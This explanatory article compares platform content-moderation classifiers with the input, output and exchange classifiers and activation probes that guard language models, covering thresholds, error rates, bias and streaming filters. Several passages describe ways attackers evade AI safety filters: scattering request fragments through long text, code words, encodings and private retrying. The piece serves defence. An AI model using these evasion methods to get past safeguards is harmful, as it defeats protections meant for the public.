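# Input and Output Classifiers in AI Systems Compared with Platform Content Moderation

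## What content classifiers do on platforms and in AI systems

A content classifier is a program that sorts text, images or video into categories, most often into what a company's rules allow and what they forbid. Social media companies have used classifiers for years to find posts that break their rules, such as hate speech, nudity, spam and support for terrorism. Companies that sell access to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also use classifiers to check what users ask and what the model answers. These classifiers can stop an answer partway through.

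Platforms and AI systems use much of the same classifier technology. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that labels posts under a developer's written policy and explains each label. Platforms also have a long record of failures in automated moderation. Whether the filters around AI models share these weaknesses depends partly on the classifiers and partly on the arrangements around them, and the arrangements differ much more than the classifiers do.

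### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a function that takes in text and outputs a number, often between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the text is to belong to some category. Developers usually train the function by collecting examples with labels such as "violating" and "harmless" and running a learning algorithm that adjusts the function until its scores fit the labels. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* calls this perhaps the best-understood use of machine learning in moderation.

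A classifier's score has no effect until a company chooses a threshold and what happens to content that scores above it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses separate software for prediction and enforcement. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and an enforcement system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human reviewer. Microsoft's classifiers for the AI models it offers through its Azure cloud use a coarser scale, grading text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). The default setting blocks anything graded medium or above, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*.

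Any threshold produces mistakes, and there are several ways to count them. In a made-up example, a classifier has scored 10,000 posts, of which 100 actually break the rules.

| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 120 harmless posts that the classifier flagged are false positives. The 20 violating posts that it missed are false negatives. The usual measures all come from these cells:

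- Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier caught: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules: 80 of 200, or 40%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flagged: 120 of 9,900, or about 1.2%.
- The flag rate is the share of all posts that it flagged, rightly or wrongly: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- Prevalence is how common violations are to begin with: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

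So a report could accurately state that this classifier errs on 1.2% of harmless posts, or that 60% of its flags are wrong. Precision also depends on prevalence. If only 10 of the 10,000 posts broke the rules, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the classifier would flag about 129 posts, of which 8 would break the rules. Precision would drop to roughly 6%. This matters for AI filters that detect requests for help with biological weapons, since presumably very few people ask a chatbot for that.

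Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If a developer raises it until only 60 posts are flagged, 50 of them violating, precision rises to 83% and recall falls to 50%. Improving both at once requires a better classifier.

Developers often start from the flag rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic set their filters' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the filters resisted attack. The flag rate is convenient because a company can measure it on its own traffic without labeling anything. When violations are much rarer than flags, it is also close to the false positive rate, but it doesn't measure how many violations the filters miss.

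According to Meta's *Precision*, the company estimates precision by having people label a sample of the posts it has acted against. Sometimes two people review each post, and a third breaks ties. The estimate covers decisions made by human reviewers as well as by software, so it does not measure the precision of a classifier alone. A sample of removed posts also cannot be used to estimate recall, because the violating posts that were missed are among those that stayed up.

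A prevalence figure should state whether it is a share of posts or of views. The table counts posts, but Meta measures the share of all content views on Facebook that were of content that broke the rules. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) argues that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes does far more harm than a piece seen ten times in half an hour. Facebook (2019) added that some content goes viral quickly while other content sits online for a long time unseen. If 1% of posts break the rules, they could therefore account for far more or far less than 1% of views.

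What counts as a mistake also depends on what the rules were meant to catch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of its rules. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions. These included dual-use requests, which could help someone develop a vaccine or build a weapon, and a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic later shrank the margin but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology. If a virologist's legitimate request is blocked, the classifier has still worked correctly under the company's definition, because virology is within the scope of its rules.

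### The path of a post through a platform

*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020), one of the first scholarly accounts of these systems, divides them by how they identify content. Matching systems compare an upload with a database of known items, using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Predictive systems are classifiers in the sense above, and they handle previously unseen content.

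Matching can block a post before it appears. In 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the first 24 hours, users tried to post versions of the video on Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of them at upload. When material matches nothing in a database, platforms mostly act after publication.

Once a post is up, a classifier scores it, and other users may report it. The software may remove the post with no human involved if it is nearly certain of a violation, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). Less certain cases go to people, so in effect the score has two thresholds, a high one for removal and a lower one for review. Facebook said in 2018 that it removed terrorist content automatically only when the tool was confident enough that its decision would be more accurate than a human reviewer's.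 Gorwa and colleagues found this claim strange, since the tool's accuracy would normally be measured against reviewers' decisions.

Meta ranks cases for human review by severity, by how fast the content is spreading and by how likely it is to be a violation, rather than by order of arrival. Each reviewer then works through a queue. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example of content that software often can't classify with confidence, because the judgment depends heavily on how the people involved know each other. These posts go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can escalate them. The reviewers' decisions become training data for the next version of the classifier.

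Meta's policy in *Taking action* is to remove some content and to reduce the reach of, or put a warning on, some content that doesn't warrant removal. *Taking down violating content* explains that when Meta removes a post, it notifies the person who posted it, tries to name the rule the post broke, and may add a strike to the account. Enough strikes can lead Meta to restrict or disable the account. The user can usually appeal, and Meta then reviews the post again.

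According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, EU law requires hosting services to give affected users a statement of reasons for each removal or restriction. It also requires providers to publish reports that include the error rates of their automated moderation.

Content enforcement is shifting from people toward software. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement". Under the plan, users can still report content and appeal decisions, and people will still make the most consequential decisions.

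Scholars had doubts about this direction from early on. Gorwa and colleagues argued that classifiers are poor at judgments that depend on context, citing the removal from YouTube of thousands of videos that activists had uploaded to document atrocities in the Syrian civil war. They worried more that, even with better accuracy, automation would make moderation harder to audit, could harm some groups more than others, and would hide the fact that somebody made a political choice about what people may say. Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, questioned the usual justification that platforms are too large to moderate any other way. He wrote that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, it is not clear that they should.

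### The path of a prompt through an AI service

A request to a chatbot passes through a shorter sequence, in which the service checks the prompt, the model generates an answer, and the service checks the answer before the user receives it. An input classifier checks only the prompt, and an output classifier checks only the answer. Some newer systems use an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

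Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* documents each step of filtering on Azure. If the input check finds prohibited content, the service returns an error to the software that sent the prompt, with advice to modify the prompt and try again. If the prompt passes and streaming is off, the service normally withholds an answer that fails the output check. With streaming on, it sends segments to the user as the model completes them and stops when it detects prohibited content, so the user keeps the first part. If the filter is down or too slow, the service sends the answer unfiltered, with an error note for the developer. A platform whose classifier fails can later scan the posts it missed and remove the bad ones, but an AI service cannot take back an answer that someone has already read.

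Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. The service's response to a block depends on the subject. It refuses outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. For many cybersecurity requests, it reruns the request on a less capable model and tells the user that it has done so.

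A block by a classifier is different from a refusal by the model, although the two can look much the same to the user. Developers train models to decline some requests, which they do in ordinary text. A classifier is separate from the model and stops its response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a different format for each, and the classifier's includes a category, such as cyber harm, and a short explanation.

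### What differs around the classifier

On a platform, users write the content and the company decides whether to carry it. In an AI service, the user writes the prompt, but the company's own model writes the answer. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that once a user posts AI-generated content on social media, many platforms treat it as another kind of user content and hold the user accountable, not the AI system. Because its own model writes the answer, an AI company can train the model to answer differently or send the question to a weaker model, options a platform doesn't have with its users' posts.

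A post on a platform can reach millions of people, and much of platform moderation depends on that reach, including ranking cases by virality and counting views. An answer in a chat usually has one reader, so limiting its reach makes no sense, and any harm depends largely on what that reader does with it. One reader may be enough for a nerve agent recipe to cause harm, while the harm from a slur depends heavily on whether other people see it.

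On a platform, the target of harassment or a stranger can report a post that the classifier missed, but in a private chat, the only person who sees a harmful answer is often the one who wanted it. Anthropic offers a report button, but for conversations that a user has shared with others. AI companies are therefore likely to get more complaints about harmless requests their filters blocked than about harmful ones they missed, and they have to look for the missed ones themselves. Platforms also built large staffs for this work, and *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) observed that AI companies, much younger and smaller at the time, had no teams on that scale.

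Last, a user whose request to an AI system is blocked can reword the prompt and try again in private. A user who loses a post on a platform can appeal or post a new version, but other users and the platform's matching systems may find the new version. The appeals process in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* covers banned accounts and warnings, and OpenAI likewise offers reviews of account warnings and closures. For a single blocked request, Anthropic advises users to edit the message and retry, or to send feedback. Retrying is quick and convenient for an honest user with a false positive, but it also lets someone probing the filter learn which wording gets through without other users seeing the attempts.

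Retrying can cost money, though. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, in order "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", and it also considers an account's trust signals. As of September 2026, it charged for these requests only in the categories where it found its false positive rates to be lowest, including biology. It did not charge for requests that its cybersecurity classifiers blocked before any output.

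## How moderation classifiers were adapted for language models

To measure how much abuse language models produced, researchers first used Perspective, a tool built for comment sections. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free service that scores a comment's "toxicity" from 0 to 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, which Jigsaw is closing at the end of 2026. Of these papers, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data.

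### Perspective's labels and scores

Perspective's labels came from crowdworkers. Jigsaw's published datasets include about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters' instructions were looser and counted a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave.

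Perspective also returns scores for severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. A website can choose its own threshold but can't change Jigsaw's definitions. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions. This caused problems for RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 prompts that researchers use to test whether models write abuse. When one team rescored the prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark.

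The scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalized them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in such a dataset are toxic, only about 2% of the comments with that score would be toxic on an otherwise similar site where 1% of all comments are toxic.

### What went wrong in the transfer

A classifier also learns its raters' mistakes. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In the smaller collection, this likelihood correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive".

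They then trained a classifier on that collection and looked at its errors on tweets that the raters had not found offensive. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). This was probably because the raters had labeled so many of the tweets in African American English offensive that "offensive" was usually the right guess.

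To see whether the raters were part of the cause, Sap and colleagues asked new raters to judge 1,351 tweets. These raters decided 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. When the instructions mentioned the tweet's likely dialect, the figure fell to 33.1%.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same bias in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

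*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) tested toxicity classifiers as filters on both a language model's training data and its output. The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and three more on versions of C4 that excluded pages Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The strictest threshold left only 22% of the pages. They also built an early output filter, in which the model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt and a separate classifier, trained on Civil Comments, scored each one. The system returned the first continuation that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.

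The filters worked very well by Perspective's scores. The standard model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 44% of harmless prompts. The strictest training filter cut this to 17%, the output filter to 5%, and the two together to 1%. Human raters agreed that the models had become less toxic. But Perspective still scored some texts from heavily filtered models above 0.75, and the raters judged most of these harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter.

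This is partly because filtering had made real abuse rarer, which lowers a classifier's precision. A team that kept lowering the score would increasingly be training its model to avoid harmless text.

The filtering also made models worse at predicting text. The model trained on the most heavily filtered data predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Predictions worsened more for text about women than about men, and more for tweets in African American English than in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) likewise found that detoxified models got worse at continuing text in African American English. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers often used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the model afterwards. A model that had picked up Perspective's errors would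 still score well.

### OpenAI's taxonomy and its use of real traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for the traffic of its own models. OpenAI replaced toxicity with five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some categories have levels. Sex education is acceptable, for example, while erotica and sexual content involving minors are separate undesired subcategories. The classifier outputs eight scores, one for each of the five categories and the three most severe subcategories.

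The main difficulty was finding examples of undesired content. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, or about four in every 10,000. OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of traffic, and the team sent raters a mix of random prompts, high-scoring prompts, and prompts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They then retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process. In a test, about 40% of the samples chosen this way were undesired content, compared with 3.4% of samples chosen at random.

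Markov and colleagues found that training on real traffic greatly improved their classifier. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. When tested on real traffic, a version trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086, while adding 60,000 labeled samples of traffic raised it to 0.621.

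The synthetic examples were more useful against bias. An early version confidently classified the words "black women" as hateful. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. The classifier could no longer rely on the insult or the group's name alone. Its score for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, though some of the bias remained.

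The current version of OpenAI's moderation classifier has thirteen categories. Developers can set a threshold for each category, but only OpenAI can redefine one, by relabeling data and retraining. The taxonomy also doesn't account for some context that matters for a chatbot, so "I will kill you" counts as violence even if it is a line in a novel. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI can change the model behind the service without changing its name, much as Jigsaw did.

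### Llama Guard and the policy in the prompt

*Llama Guard*, a 2023 paper by Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta, argued that moderation services of this kind were a poor fit for chatbots because they didn't distinguish what a user asks from what an AI answers, and each enforced one fixed policy. Developers also couldn't retrain the services, which ran on small models.

Llama Guard is a guard model, a separate language model that labels text under a policy. Its prompt contains a numbered list of categories, with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each, followed by the conversation. The prompt also specifies whether to judge the user's message or the AI's answer. In one example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under "criminal planning". Llama Guard outputs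 "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any violated categories. The probability of that first word serves as a score, so a developer can still set a threshold.

To create training data, Meta took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model answer them. Its in-house red team, which normally attacks models to find their flaws, labeled the resulting 13,997 prompts and answers. To teach the classifier to follow whatever list was in its prompt instead of memorizing Meta's categories, the researchers deleted the violated category from the list in some training examples and changed the label to "safe".

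After this training, a developer can change the policy by rewriting the list, although the measured benefit was modest. On OpenAI's test data, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's, using the measure from Markov and colleagues. Adding two to four examples per category helped more, raising the score to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own classifier.

### Training data written from a constitution

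For some harms there is hardly any traffic to label. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, worked on one such harm at Anthropic, requests for help with chemical weapons, and generated their training data from written rules. These rules, the classifier's constitution, list restricted content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's announcement gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The process has five steps:

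1. A language model without safety training writes prompts that cover all the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to these prompts, and another model discards any refusals.
3. Further models translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks.
4. The researchers add a pool of harmless material, including queries written by contractors, to reduce false positives.
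5. They train an input classifier and an output classifier on the result, and choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks while keeping false positives below a set limit.

Each generated text takes the label of the category it belongs to, so people don't have to rate it. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers improved with more generated data and with more kinds of rewriting. In 2022, Markov and colleagues had found that adding large amounts of noisy synthetic data made their classifier worse. However, they already had a large set of carefully checked labels, which the noisy data could dilute, and they generated that data with weaker models.

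Developers change the policy by editing the constitution, generating new data and retraining. Anthropic's team did this when they narrowed the constitution from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to chemical weapons alone. They also greatly expanded the list of permitted content, because the first version had refused too many harmless requests.

Anthropic keeps its classifiers private, but a small company, Astroware AI, has applied the method to two guard models that anyone can download. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a constitution of 46 files and 2,940 subcategories, from which the company built about 1.26 million training prompts, only 35% of which are harmful. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that uses the same vocabulary. This takes the idea behind OpenAI's black blanket much further. For example, an arsonist and a fire investigator might both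 ask about accelerants and pour patterns, so the classifier has to learn to tell them apart by intent.

HaloGuard checks only prompts, labeling each one safe or unsafe and giving the category concerned. The smaller of its two models flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven public test sets. A developer who wants a different constitution has to retrain the model.

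### Reading the policy at run time

Retraining a classifier to find posts about cheating is a lot of work for a gaming forum. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier has to infer its policy from labeled examples, without access to the policy itself. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes both the policy and the content as input and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. It is an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. People still supply labels, but they are used to train the model to apply policies in general.

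Developers can now change a classifier's policy just by editing text. OpenAI has released a set of ready-made policies that they can paste in (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Reasoning seems to help with unfamiliar rules, as *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guard models trained to reason generalized better to custom policies.

This flexibility can reduce accuracy. OpenAI tested its models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got 46.3% right and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, according to the same report, and the written reasoning sometimes includes rules that are not in the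 policy. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out everything on the subject and Safety Reasoner to review what they find.

### One sentence under three systems

Sap and colleagues ran the sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" through Perspective, which gave it a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday." In African American English the two sentences mean the same thing, and speakers of the dialect don't consider the first one toxic. A website that filters by toxicity score can allow the first sentence only by raising its threshold above 95%, which would also let through many real insults.

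Under OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy, the sentence should pass because it depicts no sex, violence or self-harm and doesn't attack a person or group. The classifier might still flag it, but that would be an error under the taxonomy. A children's reading app might want to block the sentence for swearing, but the taxonomy has no category for that.

With a written policy, the app's developer can have the guard model flag all swearing. A service for adults can set the same model to allow swearing that isn't aimed at anyone and not to treat dialect as hostility. The instruction about dialect resembles the one that made Sap and colleagues' raters more lenient, though a guard model may not respond to it as people did. Who writes the policy also matters more. Hartmann and colleagues warn that guard models leave the choice of definition to the prompt's author, and that developers track prompt versions no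 more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

### What carried over and what is new

Guard models can consider the conversation, whereas Perspective scores each comment alone. A study listed by Jigsaw found that seeing the previous comment changed a significant share of raters' judgments, but giving it to classifiers did not make them more accurate. Context matters more for a chatbot, because an answer such as "yes, about two grams" can't be understood without the question.

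AI companies can also examine the internal computations of the model that writes the text, which platforms cannot do for posts written by people. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the main model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested an early, related method that used a simple classifier on a model's activations to steer it away from toxic text. Sharma and colleagues note that probes can also be trained on data generated from a constitution.

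| Element | Origin | In platform moderation | In filters around language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taxonomies** | Carried over | Categories such as hate speech, nudity and spam | Some of the same categories, plus others such as criminal planning and chemical weapons |
| **Labeling** | Carried over | Crowdworkers and reviewers label posts | Raters and experts label prompts and answers |
| **Thresholds** | Carried over | A high score leads to removal, a lower one to human review | Developers set a threshold for each category, or one that keeps false positives below a limit |
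| **Staged review** | Carried over | Software passes uncertain cases to people | Small classifiers pass cases to a larger model |
| **Synthetic training data** | New | Classifiers learn mainly from users' posts | Language models write examples from a constitution |
| **Conversation context** | Mostly new | Perspective scores each comment alone | Guard models can read an answer together with the conversation |
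| **Access to model internals** | New | Not possible for posts written by people | Probes read the main model's activations |

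## How a filter works while a model is answering

When a chatbot streams its answer, the user receives it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as the model writes it. A filter that waited for the complete answer would be too late to stop it. The system that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic in 2025 therefore paired its input classifier with an output classifier that scored the answer as it grew. The system refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample from Claude.ai and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's next version, Constitutional Classifiers++, changed what the filter reads and when it does the compute-heavy part of its work.

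### Why the prompt or the answer alone is not enough

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could split a harmful request into pieces, scatter them through a long text, such as a computer program, and have the model put them together. Almost all the text that the input classifier checks in such a prompt is harmless.

The meaning of an answer can depend on the prompt. If the prompt sets up the names of food flavorings as code for certain chemicals, the answer may look like a recipe, and an output classifier that doesn't receive the prompt lacks the information to detect the substitution. But some disguises, such as a standard computer encoding, can be decoded from the answer alone.

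Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right on a difficult science test. With two disguises that split up the question and obscured the answer, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. The difference was worrying because it suggested that attackers could find other disguises that reduce performance less.

### Checking the whole exchange

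Cunningham's team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt before the model begins to answer, then scores the prompt and the answer so far together after each batch of tokens.

Rescoring the conversation as the model answers helps catch requests scattered in pieces, because the model often has to reassemble the pieces in its answer. The reassembled text tends to look like a cipher, which Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block. Code words are also easier to recognize next to the text that defines them. Rescoring takes little extra computation because the classifier can store its work on earlier text and process only the new tokens in each batch.

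The exchange classifier needed no special training. The researchers took their input classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the answer as well as the prompt. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as they had with separate classifiers. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two systems protected different Claude models, but the researchers expected the classifiers to affect the results much more than the protected model did. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run because Haiku now checked answers that a smaller model had checked before.

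### A probe on the model's activations

A cheaper filter is an activation probe, which reuses the numbers that each of the main model's layers computes for a token and passes to the next layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here the a's are the activations at the current token, and the w's and the constant b are numbers learned in training. The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The total inside the brackets is the logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, a logit of 4 about 98%, and a logit of −4 about 2%.

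A linear probe uses the model's activations as input instead of the text and has no language model of its own, so running it takes almost no extra computation. Even so, on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. This probe used activations from every layer, and versions that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

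### Harmless openings

Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text, but in use the probe has to give a score at every token, before it is clear how the answer will end.

A harmful answer might open with the same paragraph of textbook chemistry as many harmless ones. Suppose that half of the answers with this opening in the training data are harmful. If training weights every token equally, the probe does best by scoring the entire opening at 50%, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to address this problem and stray high scores.

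One change is to smooth the classifier's logits. In training, the classifier used the average logit of the latest 16 tokens instead of the newest logit, so that a single odd token could not cause an exchange to be flagged. In live use, it uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average, so the system has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

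They also changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The new loss is a weighted sum of the errors at all tokens, with each token's weight proportional to eᶻ, where z is its smoothed logit. The loss therefore depends almost entirely on the tokens that the probe scores as most suspicious.

Suppose a film website wants its chatbot to describe plots without giving away endings, so it trains a probe to catch spoilers. The chatbot begins to write, "The detective hunts a killer who is secretly her brother." In the table, each word is one token, and each moving average is half the new logit plus half the previous average. The filter stops the answer when the average goes above 1, a probability of about 73%.

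| Token | Logit | Moving average | Probability from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | −4 | −4 | 2% |
| **detective** | −4 | −4 | 2% |
| **hunts** | −2 | −3 | 5% |
| **a** | −3 | −3 | 5% |
| **killer** | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| **who** | −2 | −1 | 27% |
| **is** | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| **secretly** | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| **her** | 5 | 3.5 | 97% |
| **brother** | 6 | 4.75 | 99% |

With smoothing, the filter stops at "secretly", just before the spoiler, rather than at "killer", a word that any description of a crime film might contain. The last two rows matter only in training, where the complete sentence is available.

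The harmless sentence "The detective hunts a killer who is always one step ahead" starts with the same seven words as the spoiler, so the probe has to give them the same scores. When the probe trains on the spoiler, the words "her brother" receive about 94% of the weight and the seven shared words less than 2%, so treating the opening as harmless barely increases the loss. If the last four words of the harmless sentence get logits of −3, −4, −4 and −4, then "killer", "who" and "is" receive about 83% of the weight between them when the probe trains on that sentence, because no other word in it scores as high. Training therefore pushes their scores down.

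So the shared opening correctly gets a low score. The heavy penalty for high scores on harmless text also suits a streaming filter, because a single flag blocks the rest of the answer. In the researchers' tests, smoothing and the weighted loss each reduced missed attacks, and using both worked best. A drawback of smoothing is that a violation only a few tokens long could end before the average rises.

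### The production cascade

The system that Cunningham's team designed for production, and tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a cascade. The probe scores every exchange throughout the answer. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned on data from Anthropic's constitution. It then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

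Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2. If the classifier gives −3, the final logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of 44%. If the classifier gives 1, the final logit is 1.55, or 82%. With a cutoff at 50%, the system would clear the exchange in the first case, despite the probe's high score, and flag it in the second.

The probe's threshold can be low because an exchange that crosses it only gets another check, which most of the users affected will never notice. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one escalation in a hundred led to a flag. The extra check matters because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

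The probe's score still carries more than half the weight in the final decision after a much larger model has examined the exchange, because the two make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than another separate classifier's did, even though all three had learned from similar data. Averaging helps most when errors don't coincide, and the probe and one classifier together missed fewer attacks than two classifiers together.

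### OpenAI's topic check and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's filters also begin with a check that takes little compute, but it looks for a subject instead of an attack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the current version, in which fast topic classifiers check all conversations for two subjects: cybersecurity, and biology and chemistry. When a classifier finds one of them, a reasoning model called the safety reasoner determines which category in OpenAI's list of threats the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if that category is high risk.

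This division of labor makes the first decision simpler. A question about a virology exam and a request for help with a biological weapon are both about biology, and the topic classifier doesn't have to tell them apart. As a result, the reasoner has to examine a great deal of ordinary biology and programming. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe tries to separate harmful exchanges from the rest, so fewer harmless ones should need a second look. But a harmful exchange that the probe scores too low never gets a second look. The equivalent failure in OpenAI's system is an exchange whose subject is hidden well enough that the topic classifier misses it. OpenAI reduces that risk by running topic classifiers on both the text and the model's activations, and escalating the exchange if any of them flags it.

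For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has added a more direct intervention, which it first deployed with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Activation classifiers detect patterns that suggest the model may be about to write something harmful. When they find one, the service pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, and the answer then either resumes or ends. Pausing solves part of the problem with streaming, since the user receives nothing more during the check, and a false alarm briefly delays the answer instead of ending it. OpenAI has to retrain and retune these classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models, whereas a classifier that reads text can in principle be reused.

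The reasoner also blocks some dual-use help that the model would otherwise give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Vetted life-science organizations and security researchers can apply for looser settings, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

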